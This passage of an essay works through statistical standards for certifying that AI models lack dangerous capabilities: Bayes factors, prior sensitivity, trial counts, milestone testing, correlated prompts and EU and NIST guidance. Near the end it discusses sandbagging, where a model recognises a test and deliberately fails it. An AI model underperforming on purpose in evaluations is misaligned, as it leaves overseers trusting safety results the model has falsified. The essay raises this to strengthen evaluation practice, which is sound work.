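where ν is the number of extra unknowns in H1, and λ is twice the logarithm of how much better the best-fitting value under H1 predicts the data than the best-fitting value under H0. With one extra unknown, BF01 is √n × exp(−λ/2). For 30 successes in 1,000 trials, λ is 4.43 and BF01 is about 3.5.

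The formula no longer includes the width of the prior, but it still depends on the sample size, so the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox remains. The data favour H1 only when the result is more than √(ln n) standard errors from the null value. This threshold is 2.6 at 1,000 trials and 3.7 at a million.

The method is also difficult to apply when H0 is a single value such as 2%, because H0 then has no unknowns and so no prior to widen. Ormerod and colleagues solve this by inventing a second sample that follows the same distribution under both hypotheses, which gives H0 an unknown. This solution is ingenious but may be hard to explain to a regulator.

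Cake priors also leave a constant arbitrary. If the analyst multiplies h by 4 under only one of the hypotheses, BF01 doubles or halves, so the 3.5 could become 6.9 or 1.7. Ormerod and colleagues admit this and leave the constant at 1 because it gives the simplest formula and matches common practice. They accept that any value trades false positives against false negatives. Cake priors thus give the parties a reasonable convention, but choosing another constant would not be a mathematical error.

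### Limits that hold for every prior

An analyst can avoid choosing a single prior by calculating the strongest evidence against H0 that any prior could produce. James Berger and Thomas Sellke published limits of this kind in 1987. For a result 1.96 standard errors from the null value, BF10 can't exceed 6.8 under any prior. The limit falls to 3.4 if the prior has to be symmetric around the null value, and to 2.4 if its density also can't increase with distance from the null value.

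*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* applies this reasoning to a trial of an HIV vaccine in Thailand. Of the 8,197 people who received the vaccine, 51 were infected, compared with 74 of the 8,198 who received a placebo, which gives a z of 2.06. With a prior based on the investigators' own planning, BF10 in favour of an effect is 4.0. The highest BF10 is 5.6 among priors whose density never increases away from zero effect, and 8.35 among all priors. If a regulator required a BF10 of 10, the trial would therefore fail whichever prior the investigators chose, but with a requirement of 5 the verdict would depend on the prior.

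A high limit is much less informative than a low one, because the actual Bayes factor may be far below it. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* includes a test with very little power, which uses a single observation to decide whether a variance is 1 or 1.1. For an observation with a p-value of 0.001, the paper's p-value formula gives a limit of 53, but the actual Bayes factor is 1.6.

These limits restrain people who claim to have found an effect, but not a developer who claims that nothing has changed. No test record, however long, supports an exact baseline against every possible prior, because one of those priors puts all its probability on the observed rate.

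The parties can limit how far the prior moves the Bayes factor by first agreeing which rates matter. Suppose they agree that H1 should cover only rates of 3% or more. With 20 successes in 1,000 trials, any prior on those rates gives a BF01 of at least 7.0, because 3% predicts the result better than any higher rate. The developer and the regulator could disagree about how to weight those rates and still both accept that the model passes a threshold of 5. With 30 successes, the lowest possible BF01 is 0.11, so the developer's 640 would no longer be enough.

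### Two Bayes factors that both have to pass

López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, build a decision rule from a similar worst case. They work on process tracing, a method in political science for testing explanations of a single case against documents and interviews. Researchers who use it often assign a strength to each piece of evidence by judgement. In their example, a researcher and a sceptical colleague rate the same twelve observations and get Bayes factors of 156,250 and about 15.

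The two people do agree that nine observations favour the working hypothesis (elites helped an authoritarian leader into power) and three favour the rival (weak institutions were to blame). López and colleagues therefore use only the counts. They write θ for the share of all discoverable evidence that favours the working hypothesis. θ is above one half under the working hypothesis and at most one half under the rival.

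The researcher calculates two Bayes factors. The first gives each hypothesis a uniform prior over its own half of the range. The counts then have a probability of 0.147 under the working hypothesis and 0.0071 under the rival, a ratio of 20.67. The second, worst-case factor fixes the rival at the value in its range that best fits the counts, which is exactly one half. The probability of the counts under the rival rises to 0.0537, and the ratio falls to 2.73. The researcher sets the rival aside only if the uniform-prior factor is at least 20 and the worst-case factor is above 1, and the example meets both conditions.

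It passes the first one narrowly, though. López and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis, which repeats a calculation with one assumption changed to see whether the conclusion changes. When they used a prior for each hypothesis that leaned towards one half, the factor fell from 20.67 to 7.35, too low to pass. A prior leaning the other way gave 28.08. They also found that the verdict would reverse if the researcher's search had been just 1% more likely to turn up a document favouring the working hypothesis than one favouring the rival.

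The worst case also covers only the rival's prior, so the rule settles only part of a disagreement about priors. The working hypothesis keeps its uniform prior because a critic who could choose both priors could push the factor close to zero if even one observation favoured the rival.

Model evaluators could use the same pair of tests, with "the rate is below 3%" as the working hypothesis and "the rate is 3% or more" as the rival. With 20 successes in 1,000 trials, the uniform-prior factor is about 950 and the worst-case factor is 2.5, so the model passes. With 25 successes, the uniform-prior factor is still about 125, but the worst-case factor is 0.52, so the model fails. The uniform prior favors the model, as it did in the ten-trial test. In this setting the worst-case test largely determines the verdict, and a regulator might reasonably set its threshold higher than 1.

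### Stable rankings and unstable verdicts

Two recent AI-related studies report how their Bayes factors respond to the prior. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can stand in for people in psychology experiments. They rebuilt 12 published studies and ran them on 10 models, giving each model four kinds of role instructions. Each of the 40 resulting configurations simulated 6,588 participants.

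For every statistical test, they converted the Bayes factors for the human and simulated data into probabilities, p and q, using BF10/(1 + BF10). In the simplest case, the chance that the two sets of data point to the same conclusion is pq + (1−p)(1−q). A fuller version also accounts for the direction of the effect. A configuration's score is the average over tests, hypotheses and studies, and the scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59.

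Most of the tests used default Cauchy priors. When Liu and colleagues varied the scale of these priors from 0.5 to 1, the ranking of the 40 configurations hardly changed, and its rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.998. Changing the prior odds to 3 to 1 in either direction affected the ranking more, but the correlation was still at least 0.95. This is good evidence that the prior scale doesn't determine which configuration ranks higher. Their benchmark has no pass mark, so the results don't show whether a pass-or-fail verdict would stay the same under a different prior.

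The other study does use a cut-off. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked people for their views on AI before and after they read articles about it. Some read articles that described AI systems in human terms, such as a model that "thinks", and others read versions with that language removed. Another group read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. The analysis covered 815 people.

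For the prior under H1, Hou and colleagues used a normal curve centred on zero. They set its standard deviation to one-eighth of the width of the answer scale, which they considered a small but meaningful effect. This ties the prior to a judgement that readers can dispute, which is better than an unexplained default. But about 68% of a normal curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre, so most of H1's probability is on effects smaller than the one they called meaningful. They also based the standard deviation partly on effects observed in the same study, so the prior was not wholly independent of the data.

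The warnings clearly changed opinions about AI's effect on society, with a BF10 of about 147,000, but the human-like language did not appear to matter much. Of the 26 comparisons (13 measures for each of two technologies), 17 gave a BF01 of at least 3, which Hou and colleagues count as moderate evidence for no effect. They repeated the analysis with priors half as wide and 1.5 times as wide, and describe the results as generally consistent.

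| Width of prior | Comparisons with BF01 of at least 3 | Comparisons with BF10 of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 of 26 | 0 |
| As chosen | 17 of 26 | 0 |
| One and a half times | 22 of 26 | 0 |

Their description is fair in one respect, since no comparison reached the cut-off for an effect at any width. But with the narrower prior, 12 of the 17 findings of no effect become inconclusive. If each comparison had been a certification test with a cut-off of 3, most of the certificates would have depended on the choice between these widths.

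The order of the 26 comparisons barely changes, however. The Bayes factors under the half-width prior and the chosen prior have a rank correlation of 0.998, about as high as when Liu and colleagues varied the scale of their prior. Widening the prior nearly doubles most of the Bayes factors, so their order stays almost the same, but many of them can still cross a fixed threshold.

An evaluator who reports a verdict should therefore also report how much the prior would have to change to reverse it. In the comparison on safety testing for language models, BF01 was 3.08, and a prior about 3% narrower would have brought it below the cut-off. For recommendation systems, BF01 on the combined measure of whether AI will replace human workers was 8.76, and the prior would have had to be about a third as wide for it to fall below the cut-off.

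## What a certificate of safety needs

In many tests for dangerous capabilities, the model never completes the dangerous task. How much this result proves depends on which hypothesis the evaluator sets out to disprove. In the running example, H0 was the reassuring claim that the new model still has the old success rate of 2%. A diffuse prior under H1 favours H0, so it favoured certification. Certification becomes much harder if the evaluator instead sets out to disprove that the model is dangerous.

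### Which claim has to be proved

After n trials without a success, the Bayes factor for a rate of exactly 2% over a uniform prior from 0 to 1 is

BF01 = (n+1) × 0.98^n

It first passes 10 after 12 trials, a record that at 95% confidence rules out only rates above 22%.

Now suppose the evaluator treats 2% as the lowest unacceptable rate and wants evidence that the true rate is lower. She gives the safe hypothesis a uniform prior from 0 to 2% and fixes the unsafe one at exactly 2%. The average of (1−θ)^n over the safe prior is [1 − 0.98^(n+1)] / [0.02(n+1)], and the probability of a clean sheet under the unsafe hypothesis is 0.98^n. The Bayes factor in favour of safety is therefore

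[1 − 0.98^(n+1)] / [0.02 (n+1) × 0.98^n]

Twelve clean trials now give a Bayes factor of only 1.1, because a model with a 2% failure rate would also pass all twelve 78% of the time. A factor of 10 requires 179 clean trials.

Two simpler standards need slightly fewer trials. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, a model with a true rate of 2% must have at most a 5% chance of no successes in n trials, so 0.98^n must be 0.05 or less. With a uniform prior from 0 to 1, the posterior probability that the rate is below 2% after n trials without a success is 1 − 0.98^(n+1). This reaches 95% one trial sooner because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra trial without a success.

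| Standard for a clean sheet | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Bayes factor of 10 for "exactly 2%" over "anything from 0 to 100%" | 12 |
| 95% posterior probability that the rate is below 2% | 148 |
| 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% | 149 |
| Bayes factor of 10 for "anything from 0 to 2%" over "exactly 2%" | 179 |

The gap between 12 and 179 comes from the rates that each prior covers. In the first calculation, the hypothesis opposed to certification includes rates of 50% and 90%, which a dozen clean trials easily rule out. In the last, that hypothesis is only the unacceptable rate that is hardest to distinguish from a safe one. Relabelling the hypotheses would not explain the gap, since it would only invert the Bayes factor.

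The prior still matters in the second set-up, but no prior on rates below 2% can reach a factor of 10 in fewer than 114 trials. A rate of zero best predicts a run with no failures, and even that hypothesis gives a factor of only 1/0.98^n, which takes 114 trials to reach 10. A prior that covers only rates from 1% to 2% needs 356 trials.

Jeffreys's rule about the burden of proof suits a search for laws of nature, but someone deciding whether to release a model has more reason to ask which mistake would do more harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, put the burden on developers. They want regulators to make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and they want development halted if the justification is inadequate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly makes providers responsible for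 supplying evidence of a system's capabilities and known limits.

The burden of proof can also be too heavy. If the new model has exactly the old rate of 2%, it will pass a test requiring 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% no more than 5% of the time, however many trials the evaluator runs. A developer could fairly object that an unchanged model would rarely pass. The evaluator therefore needs a gap between the rate she expects and the lowest rate she would refuse. If she would refuse a model at 4%, she could run about 640 trials and allow up to 17 successes. An unchanged model would pass this test about 90% of the time, and a model at 4% would pass less than 5% of the time. Zero successes in 74 trials would also exclude 4% with 95% confidence, but an unchanged model would achieve that only 22% of the time.

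### A range of acceptable rates

A certificate usually means that the rate is at most 2%, so a model that never succeeds should pass easily. But if the null hypothesis is a rate of exactly 2%, the model eventually fails. The Bayes factor for 2% falls below 1 after 279 trials without a success, and after 413 the evidence is more than 10 to 1 against 2%. An evaluator who flags models at that point would flag this one because its success rate is below 2%.

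A range null, "at most 2%", removes this absurdity, but the evaluator now needs a prior on each side of the boundary. If she uses a uniform prior from 0 to 2% and another from 2% to 100%, the Bayes factor for a clean sheet is

49 × [1 − 0.98^(n+1)] / 0.98^(n+1)

where 49 is the ratio of the two widths. This passes 10 after only nine trials, sooner than the single-value null did, because the unsafe prior again spreads over very high rates. If the unsafe prior runs only from 2% to 4%, it takes 114 trials. The result depends on where the boundary is and on how each prior spreads its probability within its own range.

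The probability that a model is safe also depends on the prior odds. Nine clean trials give a Bayes factor of 11, so an evaluator who started at even odds ends with a 92% probability that the model is safe. An evaluator with a single uniform prior from 0 to 100% started with a 2% probability that the rate was below 2%, and ends at 18% with the same Bayes factor. For a range null, the posterior probability is easier to interpret than the Bayes factor alone, provided that the evaluator states her prior for the whole range.

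As with e-values, the evaluator can avoid choosing a prior on the unsafe side by testing against the boundary itself, as in the calculation that took 179 trials. A threshold of 10 then limits the chance of certifying any model with a rate of 2% or more to 10%, no matter when she stops testing. Lowering that limit to 5% requires a factor of 20, which takes 224 clean trials.

### Showing that a capability is absent

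Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat certification as a one-sided test. The evaluator chooses a threshold rate, and a model passes if its successes in n independent trials are few enough to conclude that its true rate is below the threshold. The paper derives exact tests for finite samples and power curves, which show how often a model at each true rate would pass.

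The power curve matters because a strict test can still fail many safe models. With 149 trials and no successes allowed, a model with a true success rate of 0.5% passes only 47% of the time. If the evaluator instead plans 236 trials and allows one success, that model passes 67% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 2% still passes at most 5% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt Wald's sequential test, which they find needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. For example, a fixed-size test needs more than 500 trials to separate a rate of 2% from one of 0.5% with both error rates at 5%. Wald's test certifies a clean record after 194 trials, and takes roughly 330 on average if the true rate is 0.5%. The saving is smaller for an evaluator who would have accepted a short, low-power test that allows no failures.

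An evaluator who tests many capabilities and issues a separate certificate for each needs to correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by that number. For 40 capabilities, this raises the number of trials each must complete without a failure from 149 to 331. The evaluator doesn't need the correction if she issues a single certificate and requires the model to pass all 40 tests. A model that shows one dangerous capability in 2% of trials has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it, and therefore of passing all 40.

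Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. This is plausible because expensive agent tasks are often run only ten times, and ten trials without a success cannot rule out success rates of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

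The number of trials needed grows quickly as events become rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares an unacceptable failure rate with an acceptable one, usually half as high. If n trials produce no failures, the evidence favours the acceptable rate by a factor of [(1 − acceptable)/(1 − unacceptable)]^n. Kaur sets the required factor with the usual loss-based rule, which gives 100 if a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm and the prior odds are even.

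| Unacceptable rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | For a factor of 10 | For a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 items. AdvBench, with 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to yield a Bayes factor of 10 when the unacceptable rate is 1%, but none of the eight can exclude a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the feasible maximum. If the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%, seeing no failures in that many trials would less than double the odds of safety. For dangers that rare, Kaur wants evaluators to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

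Kaur also defends benchmarks against the charge that they prove nothing. They provide considerable abstract evidence when harm is fairly common. One harmful answer in 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by 6.8 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five on average. With no harmful answers, the factor is 13.7 to 1. These factors compare only those two rates, though, and an evaluator who considers 0.5% unacceptable should not take either result as a reason to release the model.

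### One attempt or a hundred

Even when the success rate per attempt has a low upper limit, an attacker who can keep trying may still be likely to succeed. At a rate of 2%, an attacker with 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what a clean sheet implies about a whole campaign of attempts.

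In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method for measuring rare successes. Evaluators divide a long task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and run it several times there. This can save a lot of testing. If an agent must pass four milestones in a row and has a 10% chance of passing each, it completes the whole task only once in 10,000 uninterrupted runs on average, but ten or twenty runs per milestone would probably reveal some of its ability.

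In one of the 2024 tests, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts such an agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. They used a 97.5% confidence level and counted each try at a single milestone as one attempt.

The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. At 97.5% confidence, the 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%, at every milestone. Suppose a failure sends the agent back to the start. To finish, it needs four successes in a row. The last four attempts of a successful campaign can end at any of B−3 positions in a campaign of B attempts, so its chance of finishing is at most (B−3) × p^4. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. (A computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185.)

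If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes, with any number of failures between them. The chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and exceeds 1% in eleven. The same 40 failures therefore support only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its milestones, compared with 169 if it does not.

| Attempts in the campaign | Chance of finishing if a failure erases everything | Chance of finishing if the agent keeps its progress |
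|---|---|---|
| 10 | at most 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 100 | at most 0.6% | 98% |

The table uses a rate of 8.8% at each milestone, so it shows a risk that the record does not rule out, rather than a forecast. Many real tasks fall between the two cases because they have checkpoints that save some progress. An agent that can store files or keep its access to a server is probably closer to the right-hand column.

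The difference becomes very large in long campaigns. For a million attempts and a permitted risk of 1 in 10,000, certification takes about 1,200 clean trials if every failure erases all progress and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies should use the larger number, even though she may then be unable to certify the model by testing.

All of these limits assume that, whatever happened earlier in the campaign, the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the prepared state in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test can't check this assumption. It fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, if it finds a route around a milestone, or if successes share a hidden cause. For example, if both steps of a two-step task succeed only when the agent happens on one lucky plan, a 10% chance at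 each step means a 10% chance of finishing, not the 1% that multiplying the two would give. The paper cites earlier work in which milestone estimates understated how often agents completed whole tasks.

### What no threshold repairs

Every calculation so far treats trials as independent, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. Suppose 150 prompts come in six families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. If success rates vary between families according to a beta distribution, a model with an average rate of 2% has about a 23% chance of producing no successes in 150 prompts, compared with 5% if the prompts were independent. The evaluator would need 13 families, or 325 prompts, to bring that chance below 5%.

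A common shortcut is to divide the number of trials by a design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation within it. The design effect here is 3.4, which reduces 150 prompts to the equivalent of 44. Kaur warns that this is only a first approximation, and in this case it overstates how much correlation weakens the evidence from a test with no failures.

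Evaluators also have to say what they counted as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience than the share of prompts. If an expert attacker sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

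Weak elicitation, a failure to bring out what a model can do, is harder to correct. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

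A threshold offers no protection against weak prompting, because the Bayes factor describes only the success rate under the evaluator's methods. If a determined user could succeed 2% of the time but the evaluator's prompts succeed only 0.2% of the time, 149 trials have a 74% chance of producing no successes. More trials would eventually reveal the 0.2% rate, but not that it is a tenth of what a determined user could achieve.

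One partial remedy is a positive control. The evaluator runs the same procedure on a model known to have the capability and records how often the procedure finds it. She must also estimate how often it would flag an acceptable model. If the two rates are 90% and 10%, a single failed attempt to elicit the capability favours safety by 9 to 1. If both are 90%, the failure is no evidence either way, even though the procedure finds the capability 90% of the time when it is present. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report these rates.

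*Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a wide margin between what a model can do in the test and what would be dangerous, to allow for later improvements in tools and methods. This precaution is sensible for a weak model but helps less with one that already has most of the relevant skills.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Suppose a dangerous model has a one in ten chance of recognising the test and deliberately failing every trial. The probability of observing no successes under the dangerous hypothesis is then at least 10%, so the Bayes factor for safety cannot exceed 10. Adding trials does not raise this limit, because they all depend on the same decision by the model. Kaur makes the same point in terms of information theory. A positive control doesn't solve the problem if the reference model has no tendency to sandbag.

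Barnett and Thiergart discuss a proposal to prevent sandbagging by training the model further on the task, which might force it to show its abilities. They think this could work where people can supply good examples, but not for skills beyond human ability. An evaluator who can't rule out sandbagging should at least include its probability in the calculation, which would stop her from reporting a Bayes factor of 1,000 when the evidence supports at most 10.

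Finally, the test has to resemble deployment. If harmful behaviour occurs only on inputs that the test never includes, the rate of harm in use could be high no matter how many trials are clean. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of shared wording, the average similarity was 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks and 0.057 between the benchmarks and the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but not how well they represent deliberate attacks, which their designers had in mind and which matter more for catastrophic risks.

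### What official guidance asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the most detailed official text on such evaluations. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, which puts the burden of proof on them. They set their own criteria but have to justify them and include a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation.

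The statistical requirements are much looser. Signatories must ensure that their evaluations have "internal validity", which, according to the glossary, they may show with large enough samples and measurements of statistical significance and power. The rules on model evaluations don't specify a minimum sample size, a confidence level or a null hypothesis. The European Commission also lets developers express risk estimates in qualitative terms, such as "moderate" or "critical". A developer could therefore follow the code with any of the standards in the first table above, although 12 clean trials would be hard to justify as a large enough sample.

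The code is stricter about the problems that statistics can't solve. Developers must use elicitation methods at least as good as those of the people who might misuse the model, and must try to minimise sandbagging. They must give evaluation teams access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, which the code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases. The code also requires "external validity", meaning the results are a suitable guide to behaviour outside the test.

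One provision, which comes close to a test of no difference, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks "within a negligible margin of error". Such a model is exempt from independent external evaluation. If a developer took this to mean that the difference was not statistically significant, a smaller benchmark would make the exemption easier to get. With 1,000 trials per model and observed rates of 2% and 3%, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

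The wording counts against that reading, because the margin has to be negligible and the developer must add a sufficiently wide safety margin. A better rule would set the largest acceptable increase and require the upper end of a confidence interval to fall below it. In this example, the one-sided 95% limit for the increase is about 2.1 percentage points, so the new model would fail if the largest acceptable increase were one percentage point. This rule would give the developer a reason to run more trials instead of fewer.

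In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a voluntary approach. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, until March 31, 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding claims that go beyond what the evaluators tested.

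*New Report*, NIST's introduction to its document AI 800-3, criticises common benchmark analyses for relying on unstated assumptions, mixing up different notions of performance and misjudging uncertainty. AI 800-3 recommends statistical models that account for differences between questions and can estimate how a language model would perform on similar questions outside the benchmark. NIST tested this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It would help with correlated trials and with generalising beyond a fixed set of prompts, but an evaluator would still need another basis for deciding which rate is acceptable.

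*Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using a power analysis to choose the number of test items and balancing power against cost. The network is a group of government bodies that includes the EU, the UK and the US. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, nor does it cover agent tests or attempts to break a model's safeguards. In those two kinds of test, finding no failures is most likely to serve as evidence of safety.

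Kaur proposes a reporting template that would let outsiders do the calculation themselves. Developers would report the number of independent trials, the number of successes, the correlation between trials, the positive control, and the threshold, with the losses and prior odds used to set it. Most of this would take developers little extra work, because they already have the information when they run the test. Yet in nine public developer documents, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials, and none that described how the trials depended on one another.
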